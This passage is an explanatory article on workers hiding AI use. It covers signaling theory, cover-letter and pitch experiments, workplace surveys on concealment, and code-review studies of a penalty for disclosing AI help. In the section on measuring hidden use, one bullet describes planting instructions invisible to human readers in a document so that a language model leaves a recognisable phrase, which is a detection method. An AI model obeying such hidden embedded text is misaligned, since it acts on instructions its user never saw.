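# Hidden AI Use in Professional Work and the Judging of Competence

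## What a work sample tells a judge, and what hidden AI use changes

Hidden AI use in professional work means using artificial intelligence to help produce a letter, report, paper, review or piece of code without telling the person who relies on it, whether or not a rule required disclosure. The AI is usually a large language model, a program such as ChatGPT that writes text or code on request. The practice raises a question of honesty and a practical one, because employers, editors and clients have long treated written work as evidence about the writer. A recruiter reads a cover letter for its contents and for evidence of the writer's care and skill. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, almost anyone has been able to produce a fluent letter tailored to the job in minutes.

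Judges look at people's work because they cannot observe ability directly. An employer does not know how productive an applicant will be and may not find out for some time after hiring, since jobs take time to learn. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) compares hiring to buying a lottery ticket. An editor choosing a peer reviewer or a client choosing a consultant takes a similar risk.

A work sample, meaning any piece of work that a judge uses to assess its maker, helps predict the maker's later performance, but only modestly. Hough and Oswald's *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* discusses a review by Sackett and colleagues, who concluded that selection methods with content tailored to the job generally predict performance better than other methods. Psychologists express the strength of a prediction as a correlation, where 0 means no relation to later performance and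 1 means a perfect one. Master-HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates*, a comparison by an assessment vendor, puts the correlation for work sample tests at 0.54 in the standard 1998 review and 0.33 in the revision by Sackett and colleagues. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in workers' performance.

Letters and portfolios are weaker evidence than a test under supervision, but they are cheap to collect and quick to read. That matters when the pile is large. Employers on one freelance site receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, as the economist Anaïs Galdin explains in the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*

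### Spence's model

Spence divided what an employer can see about an applicant into indices, such as age, which the applicant cannot change, and signals, which the applicant can. His main example of a signal was education. A signal works only if it costs able people less than it costs others, counting time and mental strain as well as money. If it costs everyone the same, everyone facing the same wages makes the same choice about it, and the employer learns nothing. Writing can meet this condition because it takes time and effort, as Galdin and Silbert (2025) note in *Making Talk Cheap*.

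Spence illustrated the idea with two groups of workers, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive group *y* and the more productive group half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has at least some threshold amount, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers will not get that much education if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, which requires a threshold above 1. More productive workers will get it if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1, which requires a threshold below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 sorts the two groups perfectly, and each new hire confirms the employer's belief that more educated workers are more productive, even though education in this example does not make anyone more productive.

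The same arithmetic applies to a cover letter. Suppose an employer would pay someone it knew was capable $60 more than someone it knew was not, and it takes a well-tailored letter as proof of ability.

| | Able applicant | Less able applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pay from a tailored letter | $60 | $60 |
| Cost of writing it unaided | $30 | $90 |
| Net gain without AI | $30 | −$30 |
| Cost of writing it with AI | $2 | $2 |
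| Net gain with AI, at the old pay | $58 | $58 |

Without AI, only able applicants write letters, so the employer can trust every letter. With AI, all applicants write them, so if half are able, the chance that a letter came from an able applicant is 50%, the same as the employer would have estimated before reading it.

The employer will notice and stop paying the full $60. Suppose it pays for average ability instead, so that a letter brings $30, and still takes a missing letter as a bad sign. Everyone then keeps writing letters, for a net gain of $28 each, which leaves the able applicant $2 worse off than before and the less able one $28 better off. Spence foresaw this kind of outcome, which he described as "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information". Judd Kessler, an economist at Wharton, thinks this has happened to the tailored cover letter. He adds that a letter also used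 to show the applicant's interest in that particular job, because nobody spent hours on a letter for a job they did not want.

In the example, nobody has to spend an evening writing, but an employer who needs an able person then picks the wrong one half the time.

If AI had instead cut the two costs to $10 and $70, the less able would still have stayed out and the letter would have worked as before. Judges can also ask for more impressive work. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models applicants who can buy AI help that the employer cannot observe. When AI makes imitation easier, strong applicants have to produce more impressive work to stand apart, and the extra work can exceed what the tool saved them, even if the employer still identifies them correctly. The alternative in Vaccari's model is evidence that AI is less able to supply, such as a supervised work trial,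 but an employer can run only a limited number of these.

### When AI helps weak applicants most

The $2 letter is an extreme case because it makes all applicants identical. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, allow for differences by treating the quality of a pitch as the sum of the writer's effort, the writer's expertise, the boost AI gives that writer, and chance. The judge sees only the total. The judge makes more mistakes if AI gives weak writers a somewhat larger boost, because the pitches bunch together, and fewer if AI gives experts a much larger boost, because the pitches spread apart.

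They tested this in 2023 with 343 people whose work backgrounds they knew. Some applied for jobs in data science or management consulting, and others pitched business ideas in retail or education. Each wrote about a field they knew and one they did not, first alone and then with ChatGPT. In all, 801 evaluators with experience in the field rated the pitches and estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert.

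With ChatGPT, screening errors rose by 4 to 9%. The experts' lead in ratings shrank from 0.18 to 0.13 points on a five-point scale, so the pitches became less informative but not useless. Evaluators were also willing to pay 6 to 9% more for other evidence, such as a background check. These effects are small, and the change in average squared error, the simplest measure, was too slight to distinguish from chance. The pitches were not strong evidence to begin with. Across the whole experiment, evaluators thought 36% of the experts' pitches and 32% of the others had a better than 60% chance of coming from an expert.

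Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, in *Labor Market Signals*, found a similar narrowing in conditions closer to real hiring. They had 137 students at two Dutch universities write cover letters to four multinational companies, some with ChatGPT and some without. The companies' recruiters graded the letters without knowing which had been written with ChatGPT. ChatGPT raised the average grade by more than 0.2 standard deviations and helped weaker applicants most, but it did not lead to more interviews. It improved generic passages such as the introduction and conclusion, but not the two things the recruiters cared about most, clarity and the applicant's motivation. Part of the letter therefore kept its value, at least with the free version of ChatGPT available in spring 2024.

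### Whether polish was ever good evidence

Good writing often does not go with the ability the employer wants, contrary to the assumption so far. An engineer who learned English at twenty will write a clumsier letter than an equally good engineer who grew up with it, so a recruiter who rewards smooth prose is partly rewarding where the applicant grew up. If half the variation in the quality of letters came from ability and half from unrelated fluency, quality would correlate with ability at about 0.7. A tool that made everyone equally fluent and changed nothing else would raise that correlation to 1.

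van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, call this the "clarity view", in which better writing helps an employer see the facts, and set it against the "signaling view", in which the writing is itself the evidence. In June and July 2021 they randomly gave half of 480,948 new jobseekers on an online labour market a tool that marked errors in their profiles and suggested fixes. Those with the tool were 8% more likely to get hired. If it had been disguising weak workers, employers should have been disappointed later. They were not: they rated workers from the two groups at 8.84 and 8.835 out of ten. The trial was large enough to have a good chance of catching a moderate drop in quality among the extra hires, though a small one could have slipped through.

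The experiment by Cowgill and colleagues gives the clarity view some further support. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped experts more than non-experts, and evaluators' errors fell on one of the two main measures. The suggested reason is that experts who know their trade's English terms can steer the tool better than outsiders.

This is good evidence that correcting someone's language does judges little harm and may help them. The evidence does not extend easily to a tool that supplies the content, because the 2021 software commented on sentences jobseekers had already written and could not invent a sensible answer to a client's problem.

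### Correcting, drafting and doing the work

Much confusion about AI use comes from treating very different activities as one. When AI corrects language, it fixes the spelling, grammar or phrasing of text the author wrote. When it drafts, it writes the text from facts and decisions the author supplies. When it does the substantive work, it solves the problem, runs the analysis, writes the program or forms the judgement that the reader takes to be the author's own. A judge looking for a good analyst loses little evidence of a candidate's ability when AI corrects the language of a report, but nearly all of it when AI does the analysis.

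It can be unclear which uses of AI a writer should disclose. The newsletter writer Tom Stafford ends his essay *When trusted signals collapse* by declaring that he writes all the words himself and has Google's Gemini check spelling and grammar. He adds that this time he also asked it a technical question about the paper he was discussing. Many declarations would leave out that question, and few rules make clear whether it needs to be disclosed.

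Surveys blur the difference between minor and extensive AI use. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, asked people who take paid online studies whether they had ever used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete one. Someone who had a chatbot tidy one sentence and someone who had it answer every question would both truthfully say yes. Sehgal and colleagues point out that the wording captures any AI help, including help that broke no instruction.

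Substantive use also has a downside for the worker. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) starts from the observation that early-career work both builds skill and displays it, and that AI can now produce work that looks skilled without the worker building the skill.

### Hidden use and forbidden use

AI use can be hidden without breaking any rule. Freelancer.com gave some of its members a tool that wrote their cover letters, but employers could not see who had used it. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found that the link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer then weakened by about half. When AI use is forbidden, people who use it have an obvious reason to keep quiet. In the Dutch experiment, 18% of the students who knew they would have no access to language models tried to open ChatGPT anyway.

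Hiding AI use does harm beyond the use itself, as the earlier example can show. In it, 50 of 100 applicants are able. All the able ones write their own letters, and ten of the less able have AI write theirs. The employer receives 60 letters, and there is an 83% chance that any one of them came from an able person. If the ten disclose their AI use, the employer can set their letters aside and trust the other 50 completely. If they hide it, the employer has to discount all 60, which hurts the applicants who wrote their own.

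Disclosing AI use does not fully restore a judge's accuracy. In an experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, evaluators knew which pitches ChatGPT had helped with but still judged the people who wrote them less accurately.

### Unaided skill and skill with the tools

How much hidden AI use matters depends on what the judge wanted to learn. Some samples are meant to show unaided skill, for instance because the person will have to catch errors that AI makes. Others are meant to show how well someone works with the normal tools of the job, which for many programmers now include AI. Samples made with these tools can still show differences in skill. Cowgill and colleagues describe an informal demonstration in which a trained artist and a novice each made pictures with and without an image generator, and 3,000 people rated the results blind. The generator improved both people's pictures, but it improved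 the artist's far more.

If a judge wants to see unaided skill, hidden AI use defeats that purpose, because a good answer may come from someone who could not have produced it alone. The usual remedy is to prohibit AI, and *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) suggests that evaluations which do so may restore a signal's value. The damage is narrower when the judge wants to see skill with AI tools. The finished work may still be a fair forecast of what the employer will get, but the judge cannot see what the candidate checked or corrected, and cannot fairly compare that candidate with one who assumed AI was prohibited and worked without it.

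Using AI well in a job is also different from using it well to get one. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) proves that as applicants differ more in their ability to embellish, the gain an employer can get from applicants' reports about themselves shrinks towards zero under any screening rule.

### How researchers measure hidden use

Some platforms and experiments log every click on an AI tool. Without such logs, researchers have to infer undisclosed use, which they do in four ways.

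- They ask people, either directly or through a list experiment, in which respondents report only how many statements on a list are true of them and so never have to admit to any single one.
- They compare the share of authors who declare AI use with an estimate for the whole group, based on words that became suddenly common after late 2022 because language models favour them.
- They run AI detectors, which estimate from a text or code file alone whether AI produced it and which sometimes flag work that a person did unaided.
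- They plant instructions in a document, invisible to a human reader, that make a language model leave a recognisable phrase in whatever it writes about that document.

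## Office workers: how many say they hide AI use

Managers use employees' reports, analyses and emails both to run the business and to decide who deserves harder assignments or a promotion. Most evidence that employees hide their use of AI in this work comes from asking them. In recent surveys, between a third and three fifths of employees who use AI admitted to hiding it in some way. Much of that range comes from differences in how pollsters worded the question and whom they asked.

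### The 47-country survey

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, ran the largest of these surveys. Between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, 48,340 people in 47 countries answered an online questionnaire, at least 1,001 in each country. The University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG paid for it, and the university's researchers carried it out independently. The survey company Dynata supplied the respondents from panels of people who had already agreed to answer surveys. In most countries the samples matched national statistics on age, gender and region, though in the emerging economies they tended to contain too many graduates.

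Of the respondents, 32,352 had jobs. The researchers asked how often they had done various things at work, on a scale from "never" to "very often". Two items concerned hiding AI use: "Avoided revealing when you've used AI tools in your work" and "Presented AI-generated content as your own". The widely quoted figure of 57% combines the two. In an article for Startup Daily, Gillespie reported that 61% had avoided revealing AI use and 55% had presented AI content as their own. The 57% therefore looks like an average. It cannot be the share who had done at least one of the two, which must be 61% or more.

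These percentages include everyone who answered "rarely". Without them, 42% had avoided revealing AI use and 39% had presented AI content as their own. The 61% includes both people who once kept quiet about a chatbot's help with an email and people who hide AI-written analysis every day. The first item covers any AI use, including correcting grammar.

The researchers describe the results as answers from employees who use AI, but in their summary they write only "employees". The difference is large, because 27% of employees in the survey never knowingly used AI at work.

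### Surveys by software companies

WalkMe, an SAP company that sells tools for guiding employees through software, surveys US workers every year. According to its report *The AI Confidence Trap* (2026), the share who said they had passed off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. The polling firm Propeller Insights questioned 1,000 people in July 2025 and 2,037 in June 2026, all of whom used AI in their jobs.

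Samples of that size would seldom differ by more than four points by chance, so chance does not explain a 16-point fall. WalkMe attributes the fall to workers becoming more comfortable with AI. The share who had pretended to know about AI in a meeting also fell, from 45.2% to 28.3%. Growing comfort could explain both falls, but so could a 2026 sample with more casual users, who have less to hide or pretend about.

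There is also some doubt about the starting figure of 48.7%. WalkMe's announcement (2025) gave no number for passing off AI work, but reported that 49% had claimed not to use AI in order to avoid judgement. Lichtenberg (2025), an editor at Fortune, gave that figure as 48.8%. Two separate questions may have produced 48.7% and 48.8%. If WalkMe instead compared answers to differently worded questions, some of the fall comes from the wording.

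Ivanti, which sells IT management and security software, surveyed more than 6,000 office workers and 1,200 IT professionals (*Nearly a Third of Employees are Keeping Their AI-Driven Productivity a Secret*). Slingshot, a maker of workplace software, surveyed 500 full-time US employees and managers for its *Digital Work Trends Report* (2025). Dynata recruited Slingshot's respondents, according to BriefGlance's *45% of Employees Conceal AI Use at Work, Citing Perception Fears*. TechRadar's *Intentionally hide using AI* describes a survey by PagerDuty, whose software alerts companies to technical failures, that asked office professionals about AI tools they believed their employers had banned.

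| Survey | Paid for by | Who answered | What they admitted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues, 2024–25 | KPMG and the University of Melbourne | Employees who use AI, 47 countries | Avoiding revealing AI use, or presenting AI content as their own (combined) | 57% |
| WalkMe, 2025 | WalkMe | US workers who use AI | Passing off AI work as their own | 48.7% |
| WalkMe, 2026 | WalkMe | US workers who use AI | Passing off AI work as their own | 32.5% |
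| Ivanti, 2025 | Ivanti | Office workers who use generative AI, six countries | Keeping their use secret from the employer | 32% |
| Slingshot, 2025 | Slingshot | Full-time US employees and managers | Keeping their AI use private | 45% |
| PagerDuty, 2026 | PagerDuty | Office professionals who use AI | Being ready to avoid telling a manager | About 33% |

A worrying result helps all these sponsors sell their products or services. When KPMG announced the US results, one of its executives advised companies to invest in "strong Trusted AI capabilities", a service KPMG offers. That is a reason to read the questions closely, but not to dismiss the answers. Atlassian, another software company, got a far more reassuring result in spring 2026, when nearly 80% of US knowledge workers described themselves as open about their AI use.

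### Why the figures differ

An employee who passes off AI work as their own makes a false claim about who wrote it, but one who does not mention AI to a manager may simply think it unimportant. Press reports of the Slingshot survey show how easily the two are confused. BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work* describes the 45% as the share of employees who keep their AI use quiet. HRD's *Hidden AI at work exposes urgent need for transparency* describes the same 45% as those who hide it because they see no need to report it. The motive matters for judging whether an employee is honest, but much less for judging what the employee can do, because the manager is equally unaware of the AI use in both cases.

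Other surveys measure things that only resemble hiding. The payroll company Gusto found that 45% of US workers had used AI without first asking their manager, according to Tech.co's *Gen Z Most Likely to Sneakily Use AI Without Telling the Boss*, but people can do that openly. Slack, the workplace messaging company, found that about half of the 1,008 desk workers it surveyed in Singapore felt uncomfortable admitting AI use, according to Salesforce's *Half of Workers in Singapore Feel Uncomfortable Admitting AI Usage at Work*. Some of them may have admitted it anyway. *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024) reports that 62% of 180 language model users said they had used one secretly at some point. That question covers a person's whole history with the tools, so a high figure is expected.

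Surveys give similar results when their wording, country and group match. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's 47-country survey, *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 50% of US respondents said they had presented AI-generated content as their own, according to the country summary, compared with 55% worldwide. WalkMe's figure for US workers that year was 48.7%.

People who answer online surveys may also use AI more than their colleagues do, and matching a panel to the population by age, gender and region does not correct for that. KPMG's *American Workers are Leading the AI Revolution* (2025) reported that 87% of the more than 2,100 US employees it polled used AI at least weekly. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that only 53% of US employees used it even a few times a year, although its data came from the third quarter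 of 2026, when AI use should have been higher. A panel with too many heavy users will overstate how many employees use AI. It could raise or lower the share of users who hide it, since heavy users have more occasions to hide AI but may also feel less embarrassed by it.

These figures are probably too low, because people are reluctant to admit that they hide their AI use. Gillespie and colleagues made their survey anonymous but still warn that it may understate misuse, because people tend to give answers that make them look good.

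### From users to all employees

Headlines often report the share of AI users who hide their use as a share of all workers. Fortune (2025) reported Ivanti's finding as nearly one-third of workers, but Greenberg's *A Third of Employees Keep Their AI Usage A Secret* makes clear that the figure covers only employees who use generative AI. Ivanti found that 42% of employees used AI at work, according to EMARKETER's *AI at work*. If 32% of them hide it, that is about 13 in every 100 employees.

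The same calculation gives a different result with other figures. Gallup found that 53% of US employees use AI at work. If 57% of them hide it, that is about 30 of every 100 employees. This estimate is an illustration that neither source reports. It combines a 57% figure from 47 countries in the winter of 2024–25 with a Gallup figure from one country almost two years later. Replacing the 57% with WalkMe's 32.5% for 2026 lowers the result to about 17 per 100 employees. The 47-country survey alone gives about 42, because 73% of its employees used AI at least a few times a year.

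A reasonable guess is that 17 to 30 in every 100 US employees in 2026 have hidden their AI use. That range includes people who hid it once and may have written nearly everything else unaided. The surveys did not ask how much of each person's work was affected, so the range does not mean that a given report has a 30% chance of containing hidden AI work.

### What people give as their reasons

In Ivanti's survey, employees who hid their AI use from their employers could choose several reasons. EMARKETER reports that 36% liked having a "secret advantage", the most common answer, while 30% feared that AI could lead to their job being cut and 30% expected their bosses to give them more work if they worked faster. The survey also found that 29% worried that their skills would seem less valuable, 27% did not want people to question their ability, and 21% wanted to avoid the IT department's approval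 process.

Several of these reasons make sense only if managers treat finished work as evidence of ability or effort. An employee who writes a report in one hour instead of five keeps the advantage as long as the manager assumes it took five. Once the manager knows, they may expect more work and give the report less credit.

Unclear rules are another reason workers hide AI use. In the 47-country survey, 34% of employees said their organisation had a policy guiding the use of generative AI, 6% said it had banned it, 41% said it had no policy and 19% did not know. More than half (56%) had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to. In PagerDuty's survey, 29% cited uncertainty about the rules as a reason for keeping quiet, and about 30% cited restrictive policies or coworkers' reactions, according to TechRadar.

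Clearer rules may not be enough. Gillespie and colleagues found that 67% of employees whose organisation had banned generative AI had used AI in ways that broke policy, such as uploading sensitive company information, compared with 33% of those whose organisation had no policy. Part of that gap arises because employees without a policy have no rule to break. Still, employees who break a ban have a strong reason to hide their AI use.

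Secrecy also stops colleagues from learning from one another and from working out together what counts as acceptable use. For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), researchers talked to knowledge workers who kept their experiences of AI to themselves for fear of being judged, even when they could see others around them using it.

### Differences by age

Younger employees seem to hide AI use more, although the evidence varies in quality. In the 47-country survey, 65% of employees under 35 reported careless or inappropriate AI use, a category that includes hiding it, compared with half or fewer of older employees. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often each group used AI. In WalkMe's 2025 survey, 62% of Gen Z workers said they had hidden their use. Slingshot's survey found 48% of Gen Z doing so and 45% of everyone, a gap too small to be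 meaningful in a sample of 500.

Workers' reasons for hiding AI use differ more by age than the rates do. Among Gen Z workers in the Slingshot survey who hid it, 47% were concerned about being judged and 44% thought others would see AI use as cutting corners, according to BetaNews. Older employees mostly saw no need to mention it, and 57% of those aged 45 to 60 gave this reason, possibly because they have already established themselves while younger employees are still building a reputation. But if the four age groups were of equal size, only about 60 Gen Z respondents hid their AI use, so each percentage for them could be off by 13 points.

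Young workers are also under pressure to appear good with AI. In 2025, 55.5% of Gen Z workers told WalkMe they had pretended to understand AI tools. Since 62% had hidden their AI use, at least 17.5% must have done both.

### Appraisal and promotion

Little is known about whether hiding AI use helps people's careers. These surveys rely on employees' own accounts and include no appraisal scores or promotion records. In the 47-country survey, 70% of high earners reported careless or inappropriate AI use, more than in any other income group. AI use may have helped them get ahead, or well-paid people may have more freedom to work as they like. The researchers surveyed each person only once, so they cannot tell whether the AI use or the high pay came first, and they warn against drawing causal conclusions.

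The belief that being open about AI use hurts workers has better support, since experiments such as Atlassian's found that people rate a colleague lower after learning that AI helped. But a stranger's rating in an experiment differs from a yearly appraisal by a manager who has watched the employee in meetings and seen how they handle questions about their work. Because managers have this other evidence, hidden AI use probably misleads them less than it misleads recruiters, who may see only a letter.

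Discipline is the most concrete consequence on record. In PagerDuty's survey, 48% of employees caught breaking AI policies faced formal disciplinary action, and more than half received informal guidance. These figures cover all kinds of violations, so they do not show the consequences of hiding AI use specifically.

### Asking without requiring a confession

Researchers can reduce the pressure to give a flattering answer by asking people about others. In *Underreporting of AI Use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) asked 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers' use. The students' estimates for their peers were 30 points higher than their reports of their own use. KQED notes that students may have understated their own use, overestimated other people's, or both. Kale thinks many understated it out of shame, because students do not want their peers to think they are dishonest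 or unable to do the work.

The 47-country survey found a similar gap, with 47% of employees admitting to using AI in ways that could be considered inappropriate and 63% saying they had seen or heard of others doing so. The gap could exist even if everyone answered honestly. If one employee in ten misused AI, and did so openly, someone with ten colleagues would have a 65% chance of working with at least one who did.

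A list experiment avoids asking people to guess about others. The researcher gives half the respondents four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have presented AI-written work as my own". Everyone reports only how many are true. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.4, about 40% of people must have agreed with the sensitive statement. As *Hidden Topics* (2026) sets out, the method works only if adding the sensitive statement does not change how people answer the others. When researchers have checked individual answers against the truth, list experiments have not always done better than direct questions, because the unusual format confuses some people.

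*Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) uses a list experiment to study cheating with AI among Vietnamese undergraduates. Students face rules on cheating that most office workers do not, so how much they understate their AI use is a poor guide to how much employees hide.

Such an experiment on employees would need a large sample. If each harmless statement applied to half the respondents, a survey of 1,000 people would measure the hidden share only to within about 13 percentage points, compared with 3 points for a direct question. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 19,000 people. The 47-country survey included more AI-using employees than that.

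## Code review: what it costs an author to admit using AI

Some employees keep quiet about using AI because they expect colleagues to think less of them. Programming is a good place to test whether they are right. Before a team accepts a change to its program, a colleague usually does a code review, which means reading the new code, commenting on problems and either approving it or sending it back. The review is meant to catch mistakes, but the reviewer also forms an opinion of the author. Researchers can therefore show reviewers identical code, change only the note about how the author made it, and see whether they rate the author lower. If the rating falls when the note discloses AI use, the drop is a disclosure penalty.

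Review software often displays the author's name, photo and job title beside the code, and these details affect reviewers. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on this. Projects on the code-sharing site GitHub accepted women's changes more often than men's when the author's gender was hidden, and less often when it was visible. Reviewers also have many chances to form opinions of authors, since 88% of the Microsoft engineers in the paper's own experiment reviewed code at least a few times a week.

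### The penalty at a Chinese technology company

Phyliss Jia Gai, Jiayi Hou and Yanping Tu ran an experiment in which 1,026 engineers at a large Chinese technology company judged the same piece of Python code. The researchers told some engineers that the author was a man and others that the author was a woman, and they also varied whether the author was said to have used AI. *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the engineers rated the author's competence 9% lower when they believed AI had helped. The average fell from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale, according to *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025). Ratings of the code hardly differed, at 7.02 and 6.90.

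Researchers often convert a gap like this into an effect size, *d*, to compare studies with different rating scales. *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings spread. The standard deviation here was about 2 points, so a fall of 0.62 points gives *d* = −0.31. If ratings follow a bell curve, an author who would have ranked in the middle of 100 colleagues drops to about 38th from the bottom.

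The penalty came from reviewers who did not use the company's AI coding assistant (*d* = −0.46), and was close to zero among those who did (*d* = −0.02). Only 41% of the company's engineers had tried the assistant in its first year, although it came installed on every work computer.

Women lost about twice as much as men, 0.83 points against 0.41. Male reviewers who did not use the assistant were the harshest, taking 1.79 points off a woman who had supposedly used AI. The 0.41-point loss for men contradicts Gai's statement to HR Reporter, in *'Competence penalty'*, that male authors faced no penalty.

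A lower rating can be fair. If AI wrote much of the code, the code is weaker evidence of the author's skill, so a careful reviewer should give it less weight. The reviewer then has to fall back on what they already assumed about the author, which lowers the rating more for anyone they already thought less of. The engineers' guesses about who did the work fit this account, since they credited women with 35% of the AI-assisted code and men with 40%, though the code was the same.

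### No detectable penalty at Microsoft

Butler and colleagues repeated the test in a company where nearly everyone uses AI. Between October 13 and November 10, 2025, 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed the same four code snippets. Each snippet came with a short description of the change that ended by stating whether AI had assisted. The researchers also gave each fictional author a title, either Level 1 (the most junior) or Principal, and kept names and pictures gender-neutral. They assigned these labels to snippets at random, so any consistent difference in ratings had to come from the labels.

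The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author (for competence, *d* = −0.07). The researchers estimated that the true effect, on their own combined scale, was between −0.13 and 0.06. A penalty as large as the one in China would have been about 0.28 on that scale, so they could rule out a penalty of that size but not a small one.

Job titles did affect the ratings. Reviewers rated junior authors' competence 0.18 lower on the same scale, and rated identical code as less readable and less secure when a junior engineer was listed as its author. The titles did not change how many comments reviewers left or whether they would recommend the author for a job.

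The AI result warrants caution. Microsoft sells AI coding tools and employs most of the researchers. The researchers did not preregister the study, or publish their planned analysis before collecting data, which left more room to choose a convenient one afterwards. Engineers emailed their answers to the study's coordinator, and some may have been wary of seeming hostile to a tool their colleagues use every day.

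The researchers also did not check whether reviewers noticed the sentence about AI, and those who missed it could not have reacted to it. In the optional written feedback, reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 comments on code with the AI label and in 7 of 236 on code without it. Some reviewers therefore noticed the sentence, but the number is unknown.

Even a reviewer who read the sentence may have learned little from it about the author's ability. Of these engineers, 97.8% used AI to write code at least occasionally, so most would probably have assumed that a colleague did too.

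### Penalties outside software

*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes thirteen experiments on trust by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, in which more than 5,000 people judged someone who had or had not admitted using AI for a task. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that AI had helped with grading, investors trusted a company 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. Job applicants who admitted AI help with a cover letter were also trusted less. Trust still fell when the disclosure said that AI had been used only for proofreading or that a human had checked the result.

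*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments on competence and effort. In one, described in *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025), 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. Participants rated the AI users as lazier and less competent than both other groups, which suggests that people object to AI in particular and not just to getting help.

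In another of the four experiments, 1,718 people acted as managers and hired someone for a visual task, with their own pay depending on how well that person did. Managers who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who did not use it either, while managers who used it frequently tended to prefer candidates who used it daily.

Atlassian tested the same question in spring 2026 with 961 US knowledge workers. All of them read the same email summarising a business proposal, with a note on how a colleague had done the work. The note mentioned AI for only some of them, and they were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a high-visibility project. Atlassian also states that they rated the colleague as ten times lazier, but this is harder to interpret than the 24-point gap because the ratio can look dramatic if hardly anyone called the colleague lazy when the note didn't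 mention AI.

Giving a better reason for using AI helped a little. Of the participants, 43% recommended colleagues who said AI had saved them time, and 51% recommended those who said it had helped them support the team and the client. Both did much worse than a colleague who said nothing about AI. If the gap averaged 24 points, roughly 70% must have recommended that colleague.

*The AI Penalization Effect* (2025) reports that people pay workers less if they use AI, but the reduction is smaller when an employment contract makes a cut seem improper. A freelancer who negotiates each job separately has no such protection.

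All these participants judged strangers, and Reif told Dolan that the penalty might be weaker for a colleague with a long-standing reputation for hard work.

### Does the penalty fade as AI use becomes normal?

The results from China and Microsoft suggest that a penalty imposed by reviewers who do not use AI will shrink as their share falls. In a rough calculation, if 41% of reviewers use AI and penalise authors by 0.02, while the other 59% penalise them by 0.46, the average penalty is 0.28, close to the 0.31 that Gai and colleagues measured. If 97.8% of reviewers used AI, as at Microsoft, the same penalties would average 0.03, too small for Butler and colleagues to detect.

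The calculation assumes that sceptics who start using AI will judge others as the early users do. Gai and colleagues did not test this assumption. They compared engineers who had chosen to use the assistant with engineers who had not, and the first group may have been more accepting of AI from the start. An engineer who uses the assistant only because a manager requires it may still think less of colleagues who rely on it.

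There is also direct evidence that using AI is not enough to remove the penalty. Schilke and Reimann found that people who knew AI well and used it frequently still trusted its users less, though Butler and colleagues note that the penalty was smaller among people who favoured technology. Atlassian measured its 24-point gap around the time that 94% of US knowledge workers in its separate survey said they used AI at work. If use alone removed the penalty, the gap should have disappeared by then.

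The workplace's attitude toward AI may matter more. Atlassian asked participants about AI norms on their own teams. Where teams celebrated AI use, the laziness penalty for disclosing it almost disappeared, and people rated a colleague who disclosed it as more efficient than one who did not. Participants were not randomly assigned to these teams, so people who already liked AI may account for part of the difference.

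Samuel Meyers and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem asked supervisors to decide whether to trust an employee's report, knowing whether the employee had used AI but without judging the quality of the work. Supervisors trusted the employee 68% of the time when no AI had been used and 24% of the time when it had, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*. Press reports disagree about how company policy affected this loss of trust. Tangermann writes that it persisted even where employers encouraged AI. Avi Blizovsky (2026), on the Israeli science site Hayadan, writes that it persisted where employers merely permitted AI, but that explicit encouragement reduced it to a level that was not statistically significant. Both accounts may describe the same result, since trust could still have dropped by an amount too small to distinguish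 from chance.

The penalty also depends on the kind of work. Reif and colleagues found that it vanished when the task was digital and clearly suited to AI, such as sending personalised emails. But *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) reports that people rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had helped, largely because it seemed less authentic. This effect persisted despite several attempts to reduce it across 16 experiments with 27,491 people, according to National Affairs' *Selling advice*.

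The penalty for admitting AI use will probably fade sooner in programming than in work that people value for its personal origin, such as stories, whose readers may want to know that a person meant them. A code reviewer mainly wants the program to work and can check much of that by reading it. It is uncertain how soon the penalty will fade, because the best evidence that it fades in programming comes from one company.

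### When staying silent pays

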